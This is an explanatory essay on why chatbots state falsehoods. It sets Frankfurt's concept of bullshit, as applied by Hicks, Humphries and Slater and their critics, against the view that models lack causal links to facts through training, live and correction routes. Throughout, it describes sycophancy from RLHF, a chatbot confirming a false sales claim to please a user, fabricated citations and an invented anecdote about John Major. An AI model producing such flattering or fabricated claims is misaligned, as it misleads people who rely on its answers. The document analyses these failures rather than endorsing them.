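# Do chatbot falsehoods come from indifference to truth or from having no causal link to the facts?

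## What is in dispute when a chatbot says something false?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a huge mathematical function whose settings (its parameters) come from training on text. Chatbots answer most everyday questions correctly, but they sometimes give a wrong date or cite an article that nobody wrote, and they word these errors as confidently as their correct answers.

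There are two common explanations. One is that the model does not aim at truth. The other is that the facts cannot influence its words or cause them to be corrected when they are wrong. These are different explanations, though people often give them as if they were one. A rough account of how a model produces an answer helps show the difference.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, put a thousand English words at roughly 1,300 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could add next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 97 per cent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds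 it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = p(w_1)\times p(w_2 \mid w_1)\times \dots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

Because the program draws each token at random, weighted by probability, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At a low temperature the program nearly always takes the likeliest token, which makes answers more consistent but not truer. If a wrong date has the highest probability, the program will give that date nearly every time.

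The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. It minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the texts *x*. This formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one if both appear equally often in the text. The model's predictions are often true because people who write about subjects such as the capital of France mostly get the facts right.

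Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, using example dialogues, ratings or automatic checks. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. RLHF makes the system far more useful, but Sharpton and colleagues note that it also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

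A model without tools produces its answers using only its parameters and the text it is given. But most people use a product that gives the model tools, such as web search, document retrieval or code execution. To run a search, the model outputs a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

### What counts as a falsehood

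The usual technical term for a model's fluent but false or unsupported statement is "hallucination". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, trace the word to psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Language models do not do this, and the technical use of the word does not imply that they do.

Researchers use different standards to decide whether an answer is "false or unsupported." *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it true.

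They propose that anyone who scores a model should first specify what the reference for truth is, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that reference. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of expectations, and the model writes in its summary that revenue exceeded them. The reference is the article, so the summary can be judged false without looking up the company. When a user simply asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the world, and "Haruki Murakami" is false because Jon Fosse won.

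Researchers also differ on how to label claims that the reference text neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. They count the addition as a hallucination even though it may be true. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim as unknown.

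The choice of standard matters because it determines which facts the model needs a connection to. When a summary contradicts the article it summarises, the facts were in the text the model was given, so lack of access to them doesn't explain the error.

A model can also decline to answer or output "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right. The model's confidence is a good guide to this if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare this to a weather forecaster who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. If a model spreads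 its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays and the program then draws one, the probabilities are well calibrated but the stated date is almost always wrong.

### Carelessness and isolation

The first explanation borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described bullshit as speech without regard for truth. A recent version, *The Polite Liar* (2025), attributes the indifference to RLHF, arguing that the training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) state the second explanation briefly in *Chatbot Apologies*, where they describe hallucinations as outputs that look like assertions but have "no connection to the truth". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) made a related argument earlier, that language models lack "grounding" in anything outside language.

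Two human cases show the difference between being indifferent to truth and having no causal link to the facts. In the first, a buyer asks an estate agent whether a roof leaks. The agent has a surveyor's report in the desk drawer but has never bothered to open it, and says the roof is sound. In the second, someone who has spent a month in a windowless room without a telephone is asked whether it is raining outside. This person may care a great deal about the answer but has no way to find out. A fine for every false statement would lead the agent to read the report. The same fine would at best lead the person in the room to say "I don't know", because without a window they could be right only by luck.

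The two explanations are easy to confuse. Joe Slater, one of three Glasgow philosophers who applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT, is a leading proponent of the first, indifference to truth. Yet in *Truth, Verification and LLMs*, Slater (2023) warns against relying on a language model because "it is not verifying things with the real world". That objection would apply equally to a speaker who cared deeply about truth but had no means of checking.

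"Indifference" is ambiguous. It can mean having no attitude or aim concerning whether what one says is true. A wall clock is indifferent to the time in this sense, but it can still be accurate. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes this view further, arguing that AI systems cannot even talk nonsense carelessly, since carelessness would require an internal state and a motivation. Wyatt, in *Output first*, reports a related objection from the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan that a human bullshitter is at least capable of caring about truth, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model is.

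Indifference can also mean a disposition to say what serves some other end even when information about the truth is available. The estate agent has this disposition, and a machine might have it too, whether or not it has a mind, because a disposition shows in behaviour. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure it with an index of how weakly a model's claims are related to its beliefs. The distinction matters because a disposition to please or to sound informed could explain why a particular statement is false, while the mere absence of an attitude, as the clock shows, does not.

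### Three routes from the facts to the words

The second explanation also needs breaking up, since a fact could affect a model's output in more than one way.

The **training route** runs indirectly from the facts, through the people who wrote about them and the training text, to the model's parameters. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares it to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps a walker find geographic north. The route can also carry mistakes from the text into the model, even when the model learns the text well. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text.

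The **live route** brings current facts to the model while it answers, through a search result, a document the user supplies, or tool output.

The **correction route** is any path by which being wrong changes the answer or the model. It could be a fact-check before the answer goes out or a penalty in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes recent proposals for reinforcement learning that explicitly penalises hallucination. Pretraining corrects the model constantly, but only for departing from the text, so it pushes the model towards any mistakes the text contains.

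Some tests already separate the first two. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on factual questions from memory, on questions with a search tool, and on long answers that had to stick to a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6 per cent right from memory and 73.2 per cent with search, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4 and 83.8 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. The memory and search tests use different questions, so the gaps do not measure what search alone adds, but they show that a system can be weak on one route and strong on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 per cent on the supplied documents, although it was given the relevant text every time.

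That last figure is a reason not to treat "connected to the facts" as a single property. The phrase could mean that information about a fact reaches the model, that the model uses the information it receives, or that a wrong answer changes something.

### Four questions

Four questions, put to the same chatbot, show how much the routes vary from one fact to the next.

| Question | Training route | Live route | Correction route |
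|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Strong | Search, though seldom needed | Strong: almost any rater or test would catch an error |
| When is the birthday of an obscure person whom the training text mentions once? | Thin | Search, if the page is still online | Weak: few raters or tests hold the answer |
| What happened in an event after training ended? | None | Search or a supplied document | A check at the time of answering; nothing from past training on the event itself |
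| What time is it in Tokyo now? | None for the time, strong for the time zone | A clock, or a time stamp in the text | A check against a clock; training can reward consulting one |

The capital of France is the easy case. Training text repeats it endlessly, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely hallucinate about capitals.

A model can learn to spell a word it has seldom met because spelling has regularities. Birthdays are harder because they follow no pattern, so learning other people's birthdays doesn't reveal a particular person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

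Their 2026 paper also gives a rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The rule is based on Alan Turing's estimate, in which the share of items that appear once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. The model may still retain some dates that it has seen only once. The rule also assumes a calibrated model and applies before post-training, which can reduce such errors. For instance, a penalty for wrong guesses could teach the model to abstain on obscure birthdays without teaching it any dates.

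Training gives the chatbot no link to the later event, which happened after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text stops. Sharpton and colleagues warn that models may generate a plausible account of such an event instead of indicating that they lack the information. A search can supply the missing report, but without a search the chatbot can reliably avoid a falsehood only by declining to answer.

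The current time in Tokyo is a different case again, because no text written in advance could contain it. Training does teach the model that Japan is nine hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time all year, but the model can't work out the time in Tokyo unless it is also given the current universal time. Training the model on the right answer wouldn't help, because that answer would be wrong a minute later.

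Both explanations can be true. Suppose a chatbot without a clock says it is 3:40 in the afternoon in Tokyo. It may well be indifferent to truth, and it certainly has no access to the time, so both descriptions fit. Only the missing clock explains why it could not get the time right, but a habit of guessing may explain why it answered anyway. Now suppose the user pastes in a report showing that sales fell and asks the chatbot to confirm that they rose, and it does. This time the chatbot had been given the fact, so a tendency to please the user is the more likely explanation.

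## In what sense could a chatbot be indifferent to truth?

Almost everyone who calls chatbots indifferent to truth takes the idea from Harry Frankfurt, who was writing about people. It isn't obvious what the failing he described would be in a language model. Writers who apply his account to chatbots keep different parts of it, and they disagree about whether the model, its user or the company that built it is indifferent.

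### Frankfurt's two descriptions of bullshit

Much of Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986, republished 1988) compares bullshit with lying. Lying means steering someone away from what one takes to be true, so a liar needs a belief about the facts, while a bullshitter does not. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma 2025) opens with this contrast. Honest people and liars both respond to the facts as they see them. Frankfurt writes, in a passage that Mishra quotes in a post about ChatGPT, that the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth at all. A bullshitter may still say something true if it happens to suit their purpose.

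But Frankfurt describes the essence of bullshit in two ways. In some places it is a lack of concern with truth, an "indifference to how things really are". Elsewhere, in paragraphs that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, it is concealment. Bullshitters need not deceive anyone about the facts or about their own beliefs, but they always misrepresent what they are up to, by passing themselves off as trying to tell the truth and hiding how little it matters to them. Someone who openly chatters for the sake of chattering, with no concern for truth and nothing to hide, is a bullshitter under the first description but not the second.

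In one of Frankfurt's own examples of this kind, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She could hardly have known how such a dog feels, but it would be strange to accuse her of trying to deceive Wittgenstein into thinking she did.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different difficulty. He was interested in academic prose that nobody can make clear, which he counted as bullshit whatever its author's state of mind. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen recalls drafting many counterexamples to Frankfurt's account before coming to think that there were two kinds of bullshit. Frankfurt accepted in a 2002 reply that there could be several. He was especially concerned about indifference to the difference between true and false, which he thought extremely dangerous because civilised life depends on institutions that need people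 to respect that difference.

Andreas Stokke, a philosopher who works on lying, condensed Frankfurt's account into four conditions. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes them as a starting point:

1. Bullshitters are indifferent to whether what they say is true.
2. They are indifferent to what their audience believes.
3. They intend to deceive the audience into thinking that they are not bullshitting.
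4. Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same act.

Fisher's example is a politician who says, on a visit to a town, that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources) and doesn't care whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Philosophers have since produced counterexamples to all four conditions. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* points out that many, including Stokke himself and Don Fallis, have dropped the requirement of deception.

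Dropping the requirement of an intention to deceive matters for chatbots because a program without mental states can't intend to deceive anybody. It might still be indifferent to truth, depending on what indifference is.

### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

In 2024, the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for the comparison, which was already familiar. Mishra had heard the psychologist Gary Marcus make it on a podcast, and Fisher quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick making it in 2022.

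"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while soft bullshit lacks that intention. The paper supports the soft category with the example of advertising, which Frankfurt treated as a classic source of bullshit. Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys, but the advertisers seem unlikely to have been pretending to believe this.

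Their case that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they are intentions to produce convincing text, because that is what its makers designed it to do. So again it does not intend to convey truths.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of its output, and so it is a soft bullshitter.

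A chatbot could be indifferent to truth even if it is often accurate. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that true sentences are often likely ones, which may make a chatbot right more often than chance. But a student bluffing through a seminar is also right some of the time, and a bluff works better when some of it is true. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

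Suppose first that ChatGPT has no intentions. Then it trivially lacks the intention to convey truths, but so does a rock. "ChatGPT is bullshit" raises this problem and agrees that calling rocks bullshitters would be absurd. It replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or even a book, produces text and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. The paper adds that ChatGPT's sentences are usually meaningful and that its design makes attempts at bullshit succeed in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not.

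By itself, a chatbot's lack of intentions makes it indifferent to truth only in the sense that it lacks any concern for truth, as a talking clock does. The clock produces a meaningful sentence, "It is ten past four", but nobody composes the sentence at that moment, and the clock has no intention of conveying a truth. Yet it would be odd to call the clock a bullshitter, because the clockmaker built it so that its words change with the time. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could fairly answer that nobody designed ChatGPT to represent the world, but the argument would then rest on what the designers did rather than on ChatGPT's lack of intentions.

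Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, states the absence view more bluntly. When a chatbot names the capital of Canada, it does not care about giving the right answer, because "There's nothing there to do the caring." On Landes's view, a lie also keeps some connection to the truth that bullshit lacks. Landes describes a friend who wants everyone to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows about the habit can infer that he slept longer. If he had made up a low number, the listener could infer nothing.

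Landes's test gives an awkward result for chatbots. Someone who knows that a chatbot almost always gets capitals right can infer a good deal from its answer about Canada, far more than from an invented number of hours. So either the answer isn't bullshit, or bullshit can be good evidence. Landes could accept the second option and say that the chatbot still doesn't care whether its answer is true. But that indifference wouldn't explain why the chatbot is reliable about capitals and not about obscure birthdays, since it applies equally to both.

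If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument still needs them to be intentions to convince. Hicks, Humphries and Slater variously describe the model as designed to produce text that people can't tell from human writing, text that is a likely continuation, and text that convinces. Text can meet one of these aims without meeting all three. For example, the most likely continuation of a weak student's exam answer contains more mistakes and would not convince an examiner. Pretraining rewards likely text. Training on human ratings comes closer to rewarding convincing text, and training that checks answers automatically can reward correct ones.

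A model's "aim", in this loose sense, therefore depends on how its developers trained it. Wyatt reports a related objection from David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025), who argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading.

If the premise about convincing text holds for some model, it implies much more than the lack of intentions does. The model will tend to give the convincing answer over the true one when the two differ, even if the model has what it needs to give the true one. That would be indifference as a disposition, which can't be established by reflecting on the concept of intention and requires evidence about how models behave.

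The article in *Scientific American* says that ChatGPT "cannot care". It also says that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, a complaint Slater also makes on his own, and that ChatGPT's effort to sound good is never directly tied to the world. Of these points, only the lack of caring is part of Frankfurt's idea.

### Could a chatbot hide what it is up to?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more tentative about hard bullshit, because it requires an intention to mislead. They suggest two ways of finding one.

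One way a chatbot could be indifferent to truth is through its function. Developers refine a chatbot by a process that resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection gives a thing goals of a kind, as it gives the heart the goal of pumping blood. Hicks, Humphries and Slater take ChatGPT's primary function to be imitating human speech. If that function amounts to an intention, it is the intention to pass for an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda of its own. Since the program often has no agenda, it misleads people about what it is doing, which Frankfurt thought bullshitters always do.

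The other way is to take Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and wants. "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that we will predict ChatGPT badly if we assume it wants to convey the truth, and better if we assume it wants to seem like a person.

The argument from function depends on which function one picks. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) distinguishes several philosophical models of function, including one that draws on a 1973 paper by Larry Wright. On Wright's account, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump and also thump, but we have them because they pump, so pumping is their function. A chatbot's function, on this account, depends on how it was trained. If raters preferred fluent answers, then sounding fluent is part of its function. If training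 also rewarded correct answers, through raters or an automatic check, then being correct is part of its function too. In that case, the reasoning used to conclude that ChatGPT intends to pass as a person would also support the conclusion that it intends to get things right.

Commercial chatbots also usually state that they are AI programs when a user asks, which fits badly with the claim that the goal is to make readers think they are talking to a being with beliefs. The charge of hard bullshit could still hold, since a program could admit to being a machine and still give a false impression of how carefully it has considered a question.

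Dennett's stance lets us use whichever description best predicts the system's behavior, so evidence can bear more on the question. A wish to seem human and a wish to be right predict the same answer to most easy questions. The predictions differ on hard questions, where a system that wanted to be right would say "I don't know" and one that wanted to seem well informed would not.

### Users, designers and characters

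The indifference to truth may be the user's rather than the model's. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider calling ChatGPT a "bullshit machine", with its user as the bullshitter. Their example is a student who has it write an essay. The student doesn't care whether the essay is true and wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it. They add that this indifference has limits, because a student who asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and got a recipe for Bakewell tarts would not be satisfied.

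This works for the student, but many users do care about the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court brief and found that most of the cases it cited didn't exist. He was careless not to check them, but he had good reason to want real cases, since a judge can look them up. A user's indifference can explain why a falsehood gets passed on, but not why the model produced one for a user who wanted the truth.

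The authors are also dissatisfied with this version because they think it makes ChatGPT too much like a pen, which can write bullshit but never originates it. Who originates it matters in Frankfurt's account because he held that a repeated statement is still bullshit if the person who originated it didn't care whether it was true.

A year earlier, in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had attributed the indifference to the designers. They grant that bullshitting seems to require an intention and that the software has none, but they argue that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade without taking care to make it as truthful as they can. Their example is ChatGPT's claim that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion. They argue that "hallucination" suggests a malfunction, whereas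 the program is behaving as designed, which includes guessing when the training data don't supply an answer.

The linguist Mark Liberman reached a similar view on Language Log, calling the output of such systems "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One of his readers objected that companies that misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters. The reader may be right about some marketing, but a company can describe its product honestly even if it gave accuracy a low priority when building it.

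Attributing the indifference to the designers has two advantages. Designers are people, so nobody needs to settle whether software has a mind. The claim can also be investigated, because what a company rewards during training, tests before release and leaves unfixed is evidence of its priorities. This view fits one reason Hicks, Humphries and Slater give in Scientific American for choosing our words carefully, which is that treating programs as agents can shift blame away from users and programmers.

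But Bergstrom and Ogbunu set a demanding standard. Hardly any product is as accurate as its makers could make it, because accuracy competes with cost, speed and usefulness. A company that spends heavily on accuracy and still ships a model that guesses is not like Frankfurt's politician. Designers' attitudes also cause falsehoods only through the training, tools and checks the designers choose, so to explain an error, we have to identify which of those choices produced it. Bergstrom and Ogbunu point to one when they write that the model guesses where its data have gaps. Even a scrupulous designer would face gaps in the data, but would try to reduce the guessing.

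The indifference could also belong to a character. Fisher notes that Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in a 2023 *Nature* paper on role-play in language models, distinguish "dialogue agents" such as ChatGPT from the models underneath. On the role-play view, the assistant that answers a user's questions is a part that the network plays. Fisher sets the distinction aside for her own purposes, but it means that a charge of indifference could apply to the character rather than the network.

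Suppose a user asks a model for a scene in which a careful engineer argues with a salesman who will say anything to close a deal. The same parameters produce both characters' lines, and the network needs no aims to make one character careful about the truth and the other careless. The assistant that answers everyday questions might reliably behave like either character, even if the network has no attitude to truth. Any carelessness in the assistant would then be a disposition that post-training could strengthen or weaken.

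A careful character still can't supply facts that the network lacks. A novelist can write a careful doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because the novelist doesn't know the right one.

### Does bullshit need a motive?

Several critics think the comparison fails because a chatbot isn't pursuing anything. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and that without that motive the concept collapses and loses its moral force. Actors rehearsing a play and people singing along to a song are indifferent to whether their words are true, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting.

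Frankfurt's text gives this objection some support. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes him as saying that bullshitters want to manipulate their listeners' opinions and attitudes, care mainly about whether their words achieve this, and are "correspondingly" indifferent to truth. Here the indifference follows from caring about something else. Frankfurt also says in *On Bullshit* that pretentiousness motivates some bullshit but is not part of its essence. This suggests that the motive can vary from case to case, but it doesn't follow that there can be no motive at all.

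Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that soft bullshit, as they define it, needs no motive. They also argue that indifference to truth is harmful whether or not anyone means to deceive. On this view, the dispute is partly about how to use the word "bullshit".

The comparison with actors also has a weakness. A theatre audience knows that the lines are not offered as information, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose takes the answer as information. A chatbot is more like a newsreader, whose bulletin is reliable because reporters and editors have checked it, and hardly at all because of the newsreader's motives. Viewers are right to believe a checked bulletin even if the newsreader is thinking about something else, and a newsreader's sincerity does not make an unchecked bulletin reliable.

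Even if Routledge is right that chatbots have no truth-threatening motives, training could give a model a tendency to flatter users or to sound sure. This tendency could override information that the model has, and so play the role of the motive in Frankfurt's account without requiring the model to want anything. Routledge himself proposes the name "botlicking" for the danger of sycophantic responses. His objection therefore counts against inferring bullshit from the mere absence of an attitude, but it does not rule out a harmful tendency.

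Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, similarly distinguishes the text from its source. Tigard argues that a chatbot's output may resemble bullshit because no concern for truth went into it, but that the model lacks the intentions and aims Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. In Tigard's view, recent accounts have been too quick to conclude that the model has them. Tigard also gives a practical reason for restraint, which is that there may be no need to stop people's exchanges with a chatbot if they benefit and nobody is harmed.

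This objection has force against hard bullshit but much less against soft bullshit, because Hicks, Humphries and Slater already allow that the model may have no intentions and build their argument on that possibility. Routledge complains that Tigard, Fisher, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms or do so only in part. The complaint seems fair in Tigard's case.

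Others would drop the word "bullshit". In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they get facts wrong, and that these metaphors from human psychology do not help us understand the mistakes. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and recommends studying the system's structure. That advice is sensible, but dropping the metaphor does not tell us what is wrong with the structure.

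### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

Wyatt describes another proposal, by Gunkel and Coghlan, that we call an answer bullshit because of its flaws, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or fake profundity, regardless of the process that produced it. This account doesn't require the model to have any attitudes. It also applies the word to only some of what a chatbot produces, as most people would, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to say that all of it is bullshit.

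Wyatt illustrates the point with two cases. In one, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth, and none of the five it lists exists. In the other, Claude reads a draft paper as a hard-headed referee would and finds real flaws that its author had missed. It is natural to call the list bullshit but strange to call the report that. Wyatt concedes that this isn't decisive, because a better account of the process might distinguish the two cases in the same way.

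Wyatt develops the proposal with a case from Florian Cova. A waiter in Nice tells a customer that a dish on the menu is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". It turns out to be sardines in oil. The description is bullshit, although whoever wrote the menu meant it to match the dish, and an experienced diner could work out what the dish was. So a statement can be tied to the facts and still be bullshit in this sense. On Wyatt's own definition, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

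This definition does not distinguish carelessness from honest error, which was the difference that interested Frankfurt. Suppose a careful historian misreads a smudged register and gives a colleague the wrong date of birth. If the date was all the colleague wanted, the answer furthers no aim of the inquiry, so it counts as bullshit, though most people would call it an honest mistake.

A measure based on style has a similar limitation. *The BS-Meter* (2024) built a statistical model of ChatGPT's language and found that the model could relate this language to bullshit in political speech and in the workplace. The result concerns how chatbot prose reads, and a sentence with an incorrect date can read as smoothly as one with the correct date.

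The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defends Frankfurt's focus on the producer. He explains that audiences sometimes call a text bullshit even though nobody produced it in Frankfurt's way, because they reasonably believe that somebody must have. The fabricated reading list fits this explanation. When a person supplies five plausible references that don't exist, the reader can safely conclude that the person made them up and didn't care. When a chatbot does so, the reader draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, but the usual link between such texts and such authors may no longer hold.

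Judging answers alone can't explain why the bad ones occur, a point Wyatt makes by separating questions about outputs from questions about the processes that produce them. In discussing when a model is disposed to produce bullshit, he imagines one that has read only medical articles published between 2000 and 2025 and has been trained to answer every question. Asked for the birth year of Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, it will make one up. A second model, which has read widely in early American history and answers only when it has information on the topic, will probably get the year right. The models differ in what they have read and in whether they answer when they lack information, neither of which is a difference in how much they care about the truth.

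### A check in place of an attitude

Fisher tries to keep what is right in the comparison with bullshit while removing everything that requires a mind. She begins with two doubts about soft bullshit. First, indifference may be a mental state rather than the lack of one, in which case a mindless program can't be indifferent. Second, even if the lack is enough, a program may not be a speaker. Stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi" without greeting anyone. On the standard view, saying something requires intentions, and something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

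Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate this second doubt in a footnote. They reply that we can talk about a chatbot's outputs as if they expressed claims, even if strictly they don't, and they credit this idea to Fintan Mallory. Fisher's solution relies less on philosophy. ChatGPT's sentences play the same part in a conversation as a person's statements do, because its makers built it to answer. So she avoids the word "say" and defines mindless bullshitting as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. A made-up bedtime story doesn't count, because a request for one is not a fact-seeking prompt.

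Her example concerns John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time he fell in a pond, although she knew of no such event. It replied with a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major stepped too close to the edge during a visit to the countryside, fell in and came out soaked and smiling. In November she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident and that she might be misremembering.

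Fisher writes that ChatGPT appeared to have begun checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that this seems not to be so, because other users still got false stories from the same or similar prompts. Since ChatGPT draws randomly from possible answers, the same system could have produced both replies. A model might also learn to answer odd questions about politicians cautiously without checking anything. The example shows what an answer might look like after a check, but not that a check took place. Fisher's definition concerns a process, and two answers a month apart are very little evidence about that process.

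Under this definition, a minimal check is enough. The system must take some account of whether its answer is true or false, but the answer need not be true and the sources need not be good. People who repeat false claims from a poor newspaper are wrong but aren't bullshitting, and Fisher treats machines the same way. She thinks a system that assessed its answers and released only the false ones would resemble a liar and would not be a bullshitter.

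This definition does not depend on whether the speaker cares about the truth. If the person in the windowless room is asked whether it is raining and answers "yes" without any way to assess it, they are bullshitting by this definition, however much they want to be right. If they find a window and look, they are no longer bullshitting, even if they don't care about the weather. Fisher's test is whether information that could confirm or refute the answer constrains it. This is very close to the causal explanation, that chatbots go wrong because the facts cannot affect or correct what they say. The main difference is that Fisher requires only an attempt at checking, while the causal explanation requires a check that succeeds often enough to bring the answers into line with the facts.

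This also explains a disagreement about search tools and databases. Fisher holds that a chatbot stops bullshitting when it passes on a statement retrieved from an outside source or a result computed by Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers factual and mathematical questions by calculation. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply, in effect, that the chatbot is only using the database to make its answer more convincing. Both accounts could fit the same correct answer. One way to test them is to change the database entry and see whether the answer changes with it. If it does, the entry is constraining the answer, and it matters little whether the chatbot is also described as trying to convince.

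Answers that a model gives from memory are harder to classify. Fisher says that, as far as we know, models assess which word is likely to come next, not whether the result is true. So when ChatGPT answers "Paris" without looking anything up, it is bullshitting by her definition, although she accepts that the most likely words are often true because of agreement in the training text. A person who answers "Paris" at once hasn't assessed the answer in the ordinary sense either, but we wouldn't call that bullshitting, because the person learned it from teachers and atlases that had it right. The same reasoning may apply to a model that learned from text written by the same sort of people.

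## Does any causal route run from the facts to a model's words?

A model can rely on its training text as a person relies on teachers and atlases only if the facts affect that text in ways the model can learn. Several linguists and philosophers have argued that a program that receives only text has no contact with what the text is about. Most of their arguments concern whether a chatbot's words are about anything, so they bear only indirectly on factual error.

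### The octopus and the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish the form of language, its marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they take to be the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate. A language model receives only forms. They argue that no learner, however clever, can work out a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

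They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and able to talk only by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a newly built coconut catapult, the octopus sends the kind of praise B used to send, and A finds the reply sensible because A reads meaning into it. Then a bear attacks. A has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't send anything useful.

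Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, applied the argument to Google's proposals for search engines that would answer questions as an expert would. They write that a machine-learning system can't learn what isn't in its data, and that a language model's data give it no usable signal about meaning. They say a model that gets a sum or a question about time right has only happened to put together the relevant string from its training text. They even object to the phrase "making things up", because on their view the model only produces plausible strings and the reader supplies any meaning those strings have.

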